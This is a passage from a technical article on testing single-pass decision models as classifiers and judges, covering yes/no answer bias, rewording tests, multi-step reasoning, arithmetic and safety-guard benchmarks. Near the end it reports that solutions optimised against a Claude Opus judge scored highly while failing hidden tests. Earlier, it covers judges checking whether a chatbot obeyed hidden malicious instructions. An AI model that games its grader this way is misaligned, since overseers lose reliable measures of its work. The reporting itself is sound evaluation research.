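The open decision models in Chung and colleagues' test averaged between 43.2% and 56.6% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 73.2% for Jev. A result for Jev is therefore weak evidence of how a small model with the same interface would perform.

One of their experiments suggests a way to improve the question. They asked Jev what a character in a story would do next, and it was right on 65.0% of 200 items from the SimpleToM benchmark. Adding an unanswered question about what the character believed or was aware of raised accuracy to 80.5%. Following that question with either Jev's own answer or "no" every time raised it to 88.5%. The gain therefore seems to come from pointing Jev to the right issue, and there is no sign that working out each character's state of mind helped. A comparable hint for the replacement question would be that customers sometimes decline an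 offer by saying they have found another solution.

### When the model has a favourite answer

The support desk has a rule that agents must never promise a payment date. It asks the model, "Does the reply comply with our rule on payment dates?" The model wrongly returns "yes" for the reply "Your refund will be in your account by Friday". A better question is "Does the reply promise a date on which the customer will receive money?" This states what to look for, and "yes" now means the reply breaks the rule.

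If the model tends to answer "yes" regardless of the reply, though, the repair only appears to work. The model will flag this reply, but it will also flag replies that promise nothing. Testing the new question only on known violations will produce a perfect score and miss these false positives.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small open models, of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, as judges of whether chatbot replies complied with rules on matters such as privacy and transparency. In the first version of the prompt, "true" meant compliant, and the models tended to answer "true" even when the reply contained a violation. Dussert suspects that training for helpfulness makes models favour positive answers, but calls the cause an open question. The study doesn't report how often the models made this error.

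Dussert's results suggest how strong the habit of answering "true" can be. Each model judged 49 annotated cases, with four true/false questions per case, and took the test three times with the questions in a different order each time. Mistral 7B agreed with the annotations on 51.5% of the questions in all three runs, and its score on each of the five criteria was also the same across runs to one decimal place. A judge that answered "true" to everything would produce this pattern. A judge that read the cases carefully and ignored the order would be just as consistent, but it should score well above 51.5%.

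The models also gave a written reason for each verdict, and sometimes the two contradicted each other. A reason might correctly note that the reply "does not signal its limitations" while the verdict was "true". Dussert looked for contradictions in a separate benchmark, with 864 scored entries per judge:

| Judge | Reason supports verdict | Unclear | Missing or contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 91.6% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
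| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.1% | 24.4% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

The figures in the last column are probably somewhat too high, because the check searches the reasons for words such as "no" and "without" and can count praise like "no unexplained acronyms" as a complaint. More importantly, a matching reason doesn't make the verdict right. Mistral 7B had the most consistent reasons of the four models but agreed least with the annotations.

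Some errors came from taking words in the text at face value. One criterion was whether a chatbot had obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in its input. The judges sometimes counted a reply as obeying such an instruction when it merely described it. Averaged over the three runs, Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the annotations on 37.1% of these questions, compared with 81.5% for Phi-4-mini.

Dussert reports that the judge stopped favouring "true" when a new prompt told it to look for violations first and to work in two written steps. The study gives no final figures and doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so it's unclear whether the first alone would help decision models, which cannot write out steps. When another format replaced "true" and "false" with options A and B, the models picked A regardless of content, so changing the labels can replace one bias with another.

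Adding five annotated examples per criterion to the prompt raised overall agreement by 5.1 to 11.8 points for three of the judges. The examples made no overall difference for Qwen3-1.7B, because a gain of 43.7 points on hidden instructions offset losses elsewhere, including 30 points on human oversight. Each criterion had about ten cases, and Dussert puts the margin of error for a single criterion at close to 30 points, so these numbers are little more than a reason to try examples on one's own question.

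A model can also default to answering "no". In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested Ministral-3B, a general model from Mistral, on yes/no questions about whether a text violates a given rule. Before any safety training, the model never flagged a violation.

### Criteria the model was not trained on

A model may also answer a question it learned in training instead of the user's. Biskupski and Kleber tested this with five specialised models: the judge Prometheus 2 and the guards Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. A single annotator gave yes/no labels to the 534 test items, which covered eight categories, including illegal activity, personal information and harm to a brand. The guards were tested only on the six categories about undesirable content.

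On average, all five did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model of similar size to most of them, with a basic prompt. ShieldGemma was close to random guessing. Llama Guard 3 struggled with brand harm, which isn't surprising, because a chatbot that tells customers to buy a rival's product harms the brand without breaking any safety rule. However, Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen on four of the six categories within its intended use.

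Biskupski and Kleber attribute the guards' results to their training, which did not prepare them to follow extra instructions. Prometheus 2's results are harder to explain, because its developers built it for custom criteria. Biskupski and Kleber suspect that the yes/no format or the lack of reference answers interfered with its judgments. All five models are also fairly old.

Shieldstral, which Mistral built from Ministral-3B, did much better on unfamiliar rules. It takes a general instruction, a yes/no question and a text, and returns the probability of "yes" in a single pass. Calvi and colleagues tested it on rules from a new list of 52 detailed categories, none of which matches a training category one-to-one. They paired each question with one text that violates the rule and another that is harmful in a different way, so a model that only detects harmful content would fail. Shieldstral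 reached an F1 of 91.3%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which is nearly seven times as large and writes out its reasoning first, reached 94.1%.

The main explanation seems to be how Mistral trained the model. A language model rewrote harmless texts so that they violated one category but not a neighbouring one. Shieldstral then saw the same text with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". It could only get both right by using the question. Calvi and colleagues measured the effect on a validation set of similar design:

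| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Rewritten texts added | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Final blend of models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The rewritten texts added 23.3 points of F1 to the same base model on the same test, which is good evidence that this training matters. But a model can get a high F1 by answering "yes" too often. The untrained model flagged nothing and was right on 37.8% of the cases, so the other 62.2% must have been violations. A model that flagged every text would have a precision of 62.2%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 77%, well above the F1 of the model trained on public data. The figures imply that the version in the third row flagged about half of the texts that did not violate the rule. Blending it with two other versions cut that to about one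 in eight.

The training may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because nobody ran Shieldstral on Biskupski and Kleber's data. "Unseen" also has a limited meaning here, since ten of the twelve broad classes in Mistral's test have loose counterparts in the training data, and all of the rules concern harm. The result is encouraging for a company with its own definition of harassment, but it is much weaker evidence for judging brand harm or deciding which team should handle a ticket. It is also no guarantee when a maker describes its model as adaptable, since Calvi and colleagues list ShieldGemma among the adaptive models.

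Calvi and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-Safeguard's remaining lead to its size, its reasoning and its more detailed policy prompts, but they don't separate the effects of the three. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives a score of 91.8% for Nemotron-3.5-Safety, a 4-billion-parameter model that also reasons before answering. That is only half a point above Shieldstral, so reasoning alone may not account for much of the lead.

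### Testing the wording

These tests use matched pairs from the support desk's own tickets, and the flip rate shows how often a harmless change of wording matters.

The team paraphrases the question, writing roughly five versions with the same meaning. "Does the customer want to cancel?" and "Does the customer want to end their subscription?" may qualify, but "Does the customer mention cancelling?" does not. Sending the same question repeatedly does not test the effect of wording. Biskupski and Kleber repeated identical requests five times and found at least 95.54% agreement for every combination of model and prompt, but they left rephrased requests to future work.

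One test of literal reading replaces a stated fact with an implied one. For a classifier that checks whether a customer wants to cancel, "Please cancel my subscription" becomes "I've switched to another provider, so October's payment should be my last." The right answer is still "yes". The test set also needs near misses, such as "I'm comparing a few other providers", where the right answer is "no".

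**Renaming the labels** means replacing "compliant" and "violation" with "pass" and "fail", or with neutral codes, while keeping the definitions the same. The order of the options must also stay the same, because order alone can affect the answer. If the answers change, the model is relying on the names, and the team should then choose names that describe the definitions closely and test those.

**A test can keep the input the same and change the question so that the right answer changes.** *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image guards, pairs one image with two policies that require different decisions, and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. The same method works for tickets. If a message asks for a refund but not a cancellation, the model can be asked separately whether it requests a refund and whether it requests a cancellation. A model that always answers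 "yes" gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

**Reverse the polarity.** The last test asks a question and its exact opposite, in separate requests. With $q$ for the question, $\bar{q}$ for its negation and $s$ for the ticket or reply, the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to about 1:

$$S = P(\text{yes} \mid s, q) + P(\text{yes} \mid s, \bar{q}) \approx 1$$

The interface does not ensure this, because Jev evaluates each question separately. The two questions must also cover all cases between them. "Is the customer satisfied?" and "Is the customer dissatisfied?" do not, because a customer may be neither, in which case a sum well below 1 is correct.

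Suppose the questions are "Does the reply promise a payment date?" and "Is the reply free of any promised payment date?" The sums for two replies might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Model's behaviour | Reply with a promised date | Reply without one |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00 | 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.00 |
| Favours "yes" | 0.95 + 0.65 = 1.60 | 0.65 + 0.95 = 1.60 |
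| Overlooks the negation | 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Misreads the replies | 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.00 | 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00 |

For a model that overlooks the negation, the average of $S$ is exactly 1.00 here, although both sums are far from 1. The team should therefore look at the average distance of $S$ from 1 as well as the average of $S$, which shows a general lean. Sums near 1 rule out a lean and a problem with negation, but they do not prove that the answers are right, as the last row shows. The team still has to compare the answers with the labels.

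If the sums are consistently too high, asking both questions can also reduce the error. Suppose the model adds the same amount $b$ to both probabilities of "yes", and $p$ is what it would give to the first question without this lean. Then

$$b = \frac{S - 1}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid s, q) + 1 - P(\text{yes} \mid s, \bar{q})}{2}$$

With 0.80 for the first question and 0.60 for its opposite, $b$ is 0.20 and $p$ is 0.60. The correction doubles the number of questions, and a real lean is unlikely to be the same on every ticket, so the team should check on labelled cases that $p$ is more accurate than the original answer.

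Negated questions may be less familiar to a model than plain ones. About 30% of the questions in Shieldstral's image training were negated, as in "Is this image safe from violence?", but the paper describes no such questions for text. If a model handles only the plain form well, the simplest solution is to use that form and reverse the answer in code.

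## Answers that depend on several statements

Better wording does not help much when no single statement in the text contains the answer. Here is a log of add-ons on two customers' accounts:

| Day | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 | Marlow Ltd adds Backup |
| 3 | Harlan & Co adds Analytics |
| 5 | Marlow Ltd adds Analytics |
| 6 | Harlan & Co adds Backup |
| 8 | Marlow Ltd removes Backup |
| 9 | Harlan & Co removes Analytics |
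| 11 | Marlow Ltd adds Priority Support |

"What did Marlow change on day 8?" is a lookup, because one line answers it. "Which add-ons does Marlow have now?" is a case of indirection, because no line lists both current add-ons. A reader has to follow four changes in order (Backup added, Analytics added, Backup removed, Priority Support added) to get Analytics and Priority Support. A model that can find every line may still answer only "Analytics", which was correct until day 11.

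Many support questions have answers that depend on several statements, though they don't appear to. Whether a customer can get a refund may depend on a purchase date in one line, a plan in another and an exception that an agent granted last month.

### The log experiment

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark around this difference. They tested Jev 1.13.0 and 23 open configurations, 18 from nine released projects and five plain Qwen models whose option probabilities they read directly. Each log lists people joining and leaving projects. One person makes 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 changes, with other people's changes in between. Each log comes with two questions, one about what happened on a particular day and one about which projects the person belongs to at the end. Because both questions use the same log, its length and layout can't explain a difference in accuracy between them.

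A program computes the right answers, so the labels are not in dispute. The contexts run from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and every wrong option also occurs in the context, so the model cannot rule one out without reading the text. Each combination of settings has ten scenarios, with the options in three different orders.

Jev made no lookup errors at any length, or when it had to find one user's access code among as many as 64 candidates. On the final-state question, accuracy dropped as soon as there were two changes to combine, and with sixteen changes it was between 53% and 80%. Of Jev's 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the right person, such as "Analytics" for Marlow, and only 3 confused one person with another.

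These are some of the results for contexts of up to 8,000 tokens (4,000 for the two Kev models):

| Model | Lookup | Final state, 2–16 changes | Final state, 16 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 100% | 84% | 64% |
| OpenJev-27B | 100% | 95% | 93% |
| Kev-27B | 100% | 91% | 88% |
| Kev-4B | 100% | 66% | 41% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one pass | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | 100% | 96% | 100% |

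The last column is based on few scenarios, so small differences in it mean little. A high score there can also be accidental, so it is convincing only if the model also does well on the easier questions. CLM-8B, an open model that compares the state with each option by similarity, scored 80% with sixteen changes but 0% with one, and it was at chance on retrieval. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for particular options.

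Prompting did not help. With sixteen changes, Jev's accuracy was 61% with the original prompt, 61% when the team added a request to think step by step, 54% with an instruction to go through the person's entries in order, and 64% with a description of the error Jev tends to make. This isn't very surprising, since Jev cannot write out the steps it is told to take.

### Real questions

Researchers can't vary the number of steps in a real question, so Yang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B to estimate how much reasoning each question needs. They collected 1,131 items from JevBench, PubMedQA, Banking77 and HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of how helpful replies are. Qwen answered each item in a single pass, then with an ordinary written reply, and then with a reasoning phase before the reply. An item counted as solvable in one pass if the single-pass answer was right, and as needing reasoning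 otherwise. As a finer measure, the team took the median number of reasoning tokens Qwen used when it got the item right.

They left out the 93 items with disputed labels, and also the 300 HelpSteer2 items because no model clearly beat always choosing the most common rating on them. Of the remaining 738 items, 646 were solvable in one pass and 92 were not.

Jev answered 97.5% of the first group correctly and 74% of the second. Its accuracy was 99% on items that took Qwen fewer than 250 reasoning tokens and 50% on items that took more than 4,000. Qwen with reasoning stayed above 94% throughout, but this comparison favors Qwen because the team had removed the items it usually got "wrong". The other decision models were also less accurate on the second group than on the first, by 21 to 38 points, and Jev's drop was one of the smallest.

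The 74% combines two very different results. The accuracies for each source imply that 43 of the 92 items are bank messages from Banking77 and 34 are from the hard part of JevBench, whose questions involve policies, dates and rules with several steps. Jev got about 13 of those 34 right (38%) and about 55 of the other 58 (95%). The JevBench questions are the ones that most clearly require several steps. A bank message can be hard to classify without requiring any, and "needs reasoning" partly means that Qwen's single pass got the item wrong.

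A model trained to reason does not bring that ability with it into a single pass. Yang and colleagues trained Kev from two versions of Qwen3.5, one of which had already learned to reason before answering. They used the same recipe for both, with three runs each:

| | Ordinary base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, real items | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Kev-9B, real items | 90.1% | 90.1% |
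| Kev-4B, logs with 2–16 changes | 70% | 50% |
| Kev-9B, logs with 2–16 changes | 76% | 71% |

A product page that advertises a "reasoning backbone" is therefore no evidence that its one-pass answers will be better on questions of this kind.

### Finding the facts and combining them

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, separated the two abilities more directly. They generated 1,200 situations in a household game and a customer service setting. Each situation has a record that establishes eight yes/no facts, followed by four numbered rules. The models had to choose one of nine actions by applying the first rule whose condition held, or a default action if none did. For a support desk, the list might start with "If the account is locked, send the case to security" and continue with "If the order is late, offer a discount". If both conditions hold, the correct action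 is to send the case to security.

The team also asked about the facts separately. The four facts in the rules fully determine the right action, so a model that gets all four right but picks the wrong action has failed to use facts it can read. Jev and the other models in this comparison answered 97–100% of the questions about those facts correctly.

The next table shows how often some of them chose the right action when given the full record and when given only a short list of the eight facts.

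| Model | From the record | From the facts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 79.7% | 99.4% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 100.0% |
| Vega-27B | 69.1% | 91.8% |
| Cygnet | 88.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 92.8% | 100.0% |

Jev can read the facts and apply the rules separately, but it is much less reliable when it has to do both in one answer. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one whose condition also held. In 103, it responded to a true fact that no rule mentioned, and in the other 23 it chose the default action.

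When the team added Jev's own answers about the facts to the record, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 96.8%. Applying the rules to those answers with ordinary code gave 99.6% accuracy, so the answers contained the information needed to correct nearly every decision Jev got wrong.

Not all fast models have this problem. Answering without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B chose correctly from the full record 99.1% of the time, and four of the open decision models reached 95–98%. With reasoning on, GPT-6.1's main problem was instead misreading the facts. It had all four facts right in only 26 of its 86 mistakes.

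### Does a single pass rule this out?

Yang and colleagues conclude that Jev cannot make a decision that a language model makes only by writing out intermediate steps. There is good reason to expect a limit like this, because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence in a single pass. Each token it writes starts another pass that can build on the earlier ones. The team cites proofs that transformers of limited depth cannot solve some problems without written steps, including some forms of state tracking.

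The best evidence for the explanation comes from comparing the same model's answers with and without writing first. In one pass, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 77% of the log questions with several changes, compared with 96% after reasoning. On the hard JevBench questions, its score rose from 66.7% to 97.6% when it wrote an ordinary reply with its reasoning mode off. The model and the questions were the same, so being able to write probably accounts for most of the difference.

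Jev can combine as many as sixteen changes in the time it takes to give one answer, but similar records nearby interfere. It answered every log question correctly, even those with sixteen changes, once other people's entries were removed. OpenJev-27B came within a point of the reasoning Qwen on the logs without writing out any reasoning. Jev also got 68 of the 92 "needs reasoning" items right. Some of those may be lucky guesses, but most must have been within its ability.

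The logs may also be easier than they look. The latest entry about Marlow and Backup is enough to show whether Marlow has Backup, and the same is true for every other add-on. A network could do these checks in parallel, so it would not need a separate sequential step for each change. The proofs about limited depth may therefore not apply to this task.

*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a network can carry out several steps before it writes anything. The experiment replaced parts of a model's internal state, one layer at a time, with those from an input that had a different answer. Changes to the line for step 1 stopped affecting the answer at the earliest layer, and changes to the line for step 5 at the latest, which suggests that the model worked through the lines in order. Changing the written reasoning had no effect on the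 answer. This shows that such computation is possible, but not that a given decision model does it on a given question.

Jev's design is not public, so we don't know how much computation goes into each answer. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) reports that TypeSafe's documentation doesn't specify whether questions sent together share a forward pass. The short response time is consistent with a single pass, but Yang and colleagues cannot confirm that a single pass is why Jev fails. Their results apply only to version 1.13.0, not to its successor.

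These results better support a weaker claim, that models that answer in one pass combine statements less reliably than they find them. The gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 points, depending on the model and the text. A user can't infer its size from the type of product and has to measure it.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Stories about who knows what also require a reader to combine several statements. Suppose Ana puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben then moves the key to a shelf. Where does Ben think that Ana thinks the key is? To answer "the drawer", the reader must combine where the key was, when Ana left and what Ben knows about her leaving.

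Chung and colleagues included two benchmarks with questions of this kind in *Jev-ToM*. On Hi-ToM, Jev correctly answered all 30 control questions, which ask about the story itself, but only 50.0% of 124 questions about beliefs, many of them nested like the one about Ben and Ana. Each question has 15 options, so this is still far better than guessing. On a subset of ToMi, Jev correctly answered 81.6% of the control questions and 50.0% of 96 belief questions. The belief questions have two options, so Jev did no better on them than guessing.

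Writing cannot fully explain the result here either, because the old chat model GPT-3.5 scored 83.3% on the same ToMi belief questions when told to return only an option's label, with no explanation. GPT-3.5 tied with Jev on the Hi-ToM belief questions, and Jev scored far higher on belief questions about conversations in a third benchmark, FANToM (73.1% against 35.2%). So Jev is not generally bad at working out beliefs, and results on one set of stories do not reliably predict results on another.

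SimpleToM adds a step, from what a person knows to what the person will do. For example, a shopper picks up a carton of milk and can't see from the outside that it has gone sour. The questions are whether she knows it is sour and whether she will pay for it or complain. Jev answered 89.2% of the questions about awareness correctly. On the questions about behaviour, including whether the behaviour was reasonable, it scored only 44.1%, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

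This result suggests that Jev fails to combine statements, but other results make that less certain. On the 200 SimpleToM items from the experiment with added questions, Jev got 91.0% on awareness, compared with 65.0% on behaviour before the questions were added. However, the right answer to every awareness question was "no", so a bias towards "no" would inflate the awareness score. On 200 pairs from another benchmark, BigToM, Jev did better on actions (92.0%) than on the beliefs they follow from (84.5%). OpenJev-0.6B got 83.5% of the SimpleToM behaviour questions right but only 3.7% of the awareness questions, so it is very unlikely to have worked out the behaviour from what the person knew. A test has to include both the intermediate steps and the final answer, because a model can get the final answer right without the steps.

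### Testing each step

The test uses the same facts for questions of one, two and three steps, and also asks about every step alone. Suppose a record contains these three statements, along with similar ones about other tickets, companies and plans:

- Ticket 4471 came from Marlow Ltd.
- Marlow Ltd is on the Plus plan.
- The Leeds team supports the Plus plan.

The team then asks:

| Question | Steps |
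|---|---|
| Which team supports the Plus plan? | 1 |
| Which team supports Marlow Ltd? | 2 |
| Which team should handle ticket 4471? | 3 |
| Which plan is Marlow Ltd on? | 1, asked alone |
| Which company sent ticket 4471? | 1, asked alone |

The first question in the table also serves as the last step asked alone. Jev judges each question in isolation, so all five can go in one request. With a chat model, each question needs its own request so that an earlier answer can't help with a later one.

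For the results to be meaningful, every team among the options should appear in the record, as in Yang and colleagues' logs. Otherwise, the model can find Leeds by elimination. Each team should be the right answer equally often, so that the model can't score better by favouring one option. The parts must also be enough to determine the final answer. Li and colleagues check this without running a model. They look for cases that have the same answers to every part but different correct final answers. If Marlow's tickets go to Leeds on weekdays and to another team at weekends, the three statements are not enough, and the test needs a question about the day.

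Suppose 200 such records give these invented results for the three-step question:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **All three parts right** | 152 | 36 |
| **At least one part wrong** | 5 | 7 |

The model is right on 157 of 200 records, or 78.5%. It found all three facts in 188 of them, so its rate of failing to combine is

$$\frac{\text{parts right, final answer wrong}}{\text{parts right}} = \frac{36}{188} \approx 19\%$$

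with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 25%. Only 7 of the 43 errors come with a misread part. The same calculation for the two-step question, using only the two parts it needs, shows whether the third step makes things worse. If the seven had been 36 and the 36 seven, the model would have mainly a reading problem, and nothing done about combining would help much.

The table describes only the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a model that answers a part correctly when asked about it separately may not have used that fact in its final answer. To choose a repair, though, it's enough to know that the model can supply the fact.

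Anyone who wants to practise first can use MuSiQue, a public set of questions about short paragraphs. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates a model on its 2,417 answerable development questions, of which 1,252 need two steps, 760 three and 405 four. MuSiQue also includes the single-step questions that make up each multi-step question. The answers are free text, so a decision model must be given a list of options, ideally names from the same paragraphs.

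### Joining the answers in code

When the model gets the parts right and the rule for combining them is known, the best fix is to ask the model for the parts and combine them in code. In the example, code would look up the company, then its plan, then the team, and would send at least 188 of the 200 tickets (94%) to the right place. TypeSafe recommends the same approach. In a refund example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev judges only whether the customer is asking for a refund, and the application's code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. If the log is already structured data, as the add-on log could be, code can work out the current state without a model.

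Writing that state into the record for the model to read is riskier, because Jev tends to follow such a summary even when it is outdated.

Joining answers in code works only if someone can write down the rule. Li and colleagues also tested 2,783 decisions from existing agent benchmarks, where the right action often depends on a plan rather than on a fixed list of conditions. Giving Jev the correct answers to the benchmarks' factual questions raised its accuracy by only 4.0 points, from 80.6%. On 644 decisions from the household game ALFWorld, listing the relevant facts added 5.3 points, while stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object before heating it, added 16.3 points. When Jev had to name the sub-goal itself, it was right only two thirds of the time. Similarly, a support desk can't break "What should we do next for this customer?" into a fixed set of questions, so that decision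 is better left to a person or a model that can reason before it answers.

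## Counting, dates and arithmetic

Some questions about a text require arithmetic as well as reading. To answer "Did the customer ask for a refund within 30 days of buying?", a model has to find two dates in the ticket, work out the number of days between them and compare the result with 30. For "Do at least three reviewers object?", it has to decide whether each reviewer objects, count those who do and compare the count with three.

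TypeSafe acknowledges that arithmetic is one of Jev's weaknesses and advises developers to keep it in code. Public scores give little idea of how serious the weakness is. Deußer and colleagues followed TypeSafe's advice and left out the mathematical tasks, along with three others that relied heavily on dates or numbers, when they picked tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. Jev's high MMLU scores in mathematics don't show how serious the weakness is either, because the questions may have been in its training data. Tests with freshly generated numbers avoid that problem.

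### Close but not exact

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 100 generated division problems and 100 generated area problems. The area problems gave the area of a square or circle and asked for the side or radius. In both tasks, the model had to pick the nearest whole number from a list of 0 to 100, and every exact result lay close to a rounding boundary. One such problem would be 808 ÷ 33, which is 24.48, so 24 is right and 25 is a near miss.

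| Model | Division, exact | Division, within one | Area, exact | Area, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 44% | 97% | 39% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 53% | 99% | 45% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 60% | 100% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning first | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |

Duan and colleagues conclude that Jev gets the size of the number right but not the final digit. The division results fit this conclusion, because a model that could only place the quotient between 24 and 25, and then picked one of the two at random, would be exact about half the time. The area results fit it less well, because Jev missed by more than one on about a quarter of them. Both exact scores also understate how well Jev would do in ordinary use, where most results are not so close to a boundary.

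A small counting error changes a yes/no answer only when the true number is close to the limit. Suppose refunds are allowed within 30 days and a model estimates elapsed time to within a day. If the customer asked after 12 days, the model will answer correctly whether it estimates 11, 12 or 13. If the customer asked after 30 days, an estimate of 31 makes it refuse a valid request. In general, if $n$ is the true number, $e$ is the model's error and $L$ is the limit, the answer is wrong when only one of $n$ and $n + e$ is within $L$. A real model may not estimate a number and then compare it with the limit, so this is only a prediction of where its errors will be.

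### When the right number is missing

The list from 0 to 100 always contained the right answer. In practice, a list of options may not, for example when code offers three invoices for a payment and none matches. Zhong, Li and Lai (2026), in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, gave Jev sums such as 674 + 27 − 60 with three candidate answers and a "None" option. Each problem came in two versions, one with the right answer among the candidates and one without. They also asked a separate yes/no question about each candidate, and counted a case as correct only if all three yes/no answers were correct.

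| Task | Cases | Choice, right answer listed | Choice, right answer missing | Yes/no, right answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting | 100 | 99% | 7% | 99% |
| Purchase totals | 100 | 94% | 24% | 76% |
| Time calculations | 80 | 100% | 61% | 99% |
| Counting objects | 80 | 98% | 91% | 96% |
| Rounding up to full capacity | 20 | 90% | 10% | not reported |
| Calendar dates | 20 | 60% | 0% | not reported |

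In the example, the right answer was 641, the candidates were 642, 639 and 644, and Jev chose 639. Once the state contained the computed result, Jev rejected every list that lacked the right answer. So it can use a "None" option, but rarely does when it has to do the calculation itself. Counting was affected least and calendar dates most, though 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

The 99% in the first row may overstate Jev's arithmetic ability. One wrong candidate was always 2 too low and the other 3 too high, so a model that always picked the middle number would have scored 100%. The yes/no results are better evidence that Jev can do these sums, because it judges each candidate separately. They also suggest that asking "Is the total £641?" is better than offering a list of totals. In a separate set of 50 problems, though, Jev rejected 92% of wrong lists through yes/no questions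 when there were two operations, but only 66% when there were five.

If a list is unavoidable, the code can reject it whenever "None" gets a probability of at least 0.03, even if another option scores higher. Zhong and colleagues chose this threshold on 20 problems and tested it on 100 others. It raised correct rejections from 7% to 79% and lowered correct choices only from 99% to 97%. The best threshold for time calculations was 0.13, so each question needs its own threshold.

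### Arithmetic or applying a rule?

Precomputing the arithmetic doesn't help if the model still has to work out the deciding fact. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (backnotprop, 2026), a program computed the odds and labelled Jev's hand as a straight (five cards in sequence). The state also showed the opponent's two cards, both spades. With three more spades on the table, the opponent had a flush (five cards of one suit), which beats a straight. In all five runs, Jev answered that its hand was better and bet everything it had.

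With no sums left to do, Jev had to identify a flush from two spades and three spades, then apply the rule that a flush beats a straight. backnotprop added facts to see which would change Jev's decision. Stating that three cards of one suit were showing made no difference. When the state named the opponent's hand as a flush, Jev stopped betting, with a probability of 58%, and naming both hands side by side raised this to 74%. The missing step therefore seems to have been recognising the flush from cards listed in two places, which is closer to the problem of joining statements than to arithmetic.

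A lean towards "yes" is another possible explanation. Jev got all nine comparisons right when the table made a flush impossible, but no opponent could beat its straight in those cases, so always answering "yes" would probably have worked just as well. The probabilities contain some information, since the three flushes that backnotprop tried got 0.62 to 0.84 and two losing hands got 0.88 and 0.94. All of these results come from one situation in one game.

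### Can the judge solve the task itself?

A model that can't do a calculation may not be much use for checking one. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this idea by having two chat models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, grade Python code. One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. Another model wrote solutions in rounds, and each round started from the two highest-scoring solutions. Half of each score came from the grading model and half from visible tests.

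Opus gave a perfect score to a winning solution that had an off-by-one error. The solution merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, although they don't touch. Opus found the faulty line and correctly described what it did, but cited it as a reason for the score. In two searches with Opus as the judge, 90 of 96 solutions in one and 93 of 96 in the other scored highly but failed hidden tests, compared with 4 of 96 when Haiku was the judge.

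Gozel then asked both judges to solve the tasks themselves, three times each. Opus solved the interval task once, and Haiku solved it all three times. Neither ever solved a second task, which involved parsing durations and on which Opus had also accepted many wrong solutions (37 and 41 of 96). Asking a judge to do the task thus predicted where its verdicts would fail, and took 12 calls per judge.

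The samples are tiny, however. If the two judges were equally good at the interval task, three attempts each would still produce a split this uneven 40% of the time. Wrong solutions scored highly on only two of the four tasks, and Gozel ran the search with Haiku once per setting. The 96 solutions in a search are not independent, because later ones build on earlier ones. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

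Passing such a check guarantees little. In Zhong and colleagues' results, Jev picked the right sum from a list 99% of the time, but accepted a wrong one 93% of the time when the right one was missing. Failing the check is more informative, because if a model often can't pick the number of days between two dates from a list, there is little reason to trust its yes/no answers close to a 30-day limit.

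### Testing around the cut-off

If a customer bought a product on 20 January 2026, the 30th day after the purchase is 19 February, because 11 of the 30 days fall in January.

| Date of request | Days since purchase | Within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | 5 | Yes |
| 18 February | 29 | Yes |
| 19 February | 30 | Yes |
| 20 February | 31 | No |
| 16 March | 55 | No |

A model that treats 30 days as a calendar month will wrongly accept the request of 20 February, which came 31 days after the purchase. It will get the deadline right for a purchase on 20 April, because 20 May is exactly 30 days later. For a purchase on 20 February, it will wrongly reject requests made on 21 and 22 March, because 20 March is only 28 days after the purchase. The test therefore needs purchases from different months.

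Before it labels anything, the team also has to decide how to count the period and state the full rule in the question. If the day of purchase counts as day 1, 19 February is day 31 and the right answer changes. The team also has to specify whether the period starts on purchase or delivery, and which time zone applies, because a request sent at midnight can fall on different dates in different time zones.

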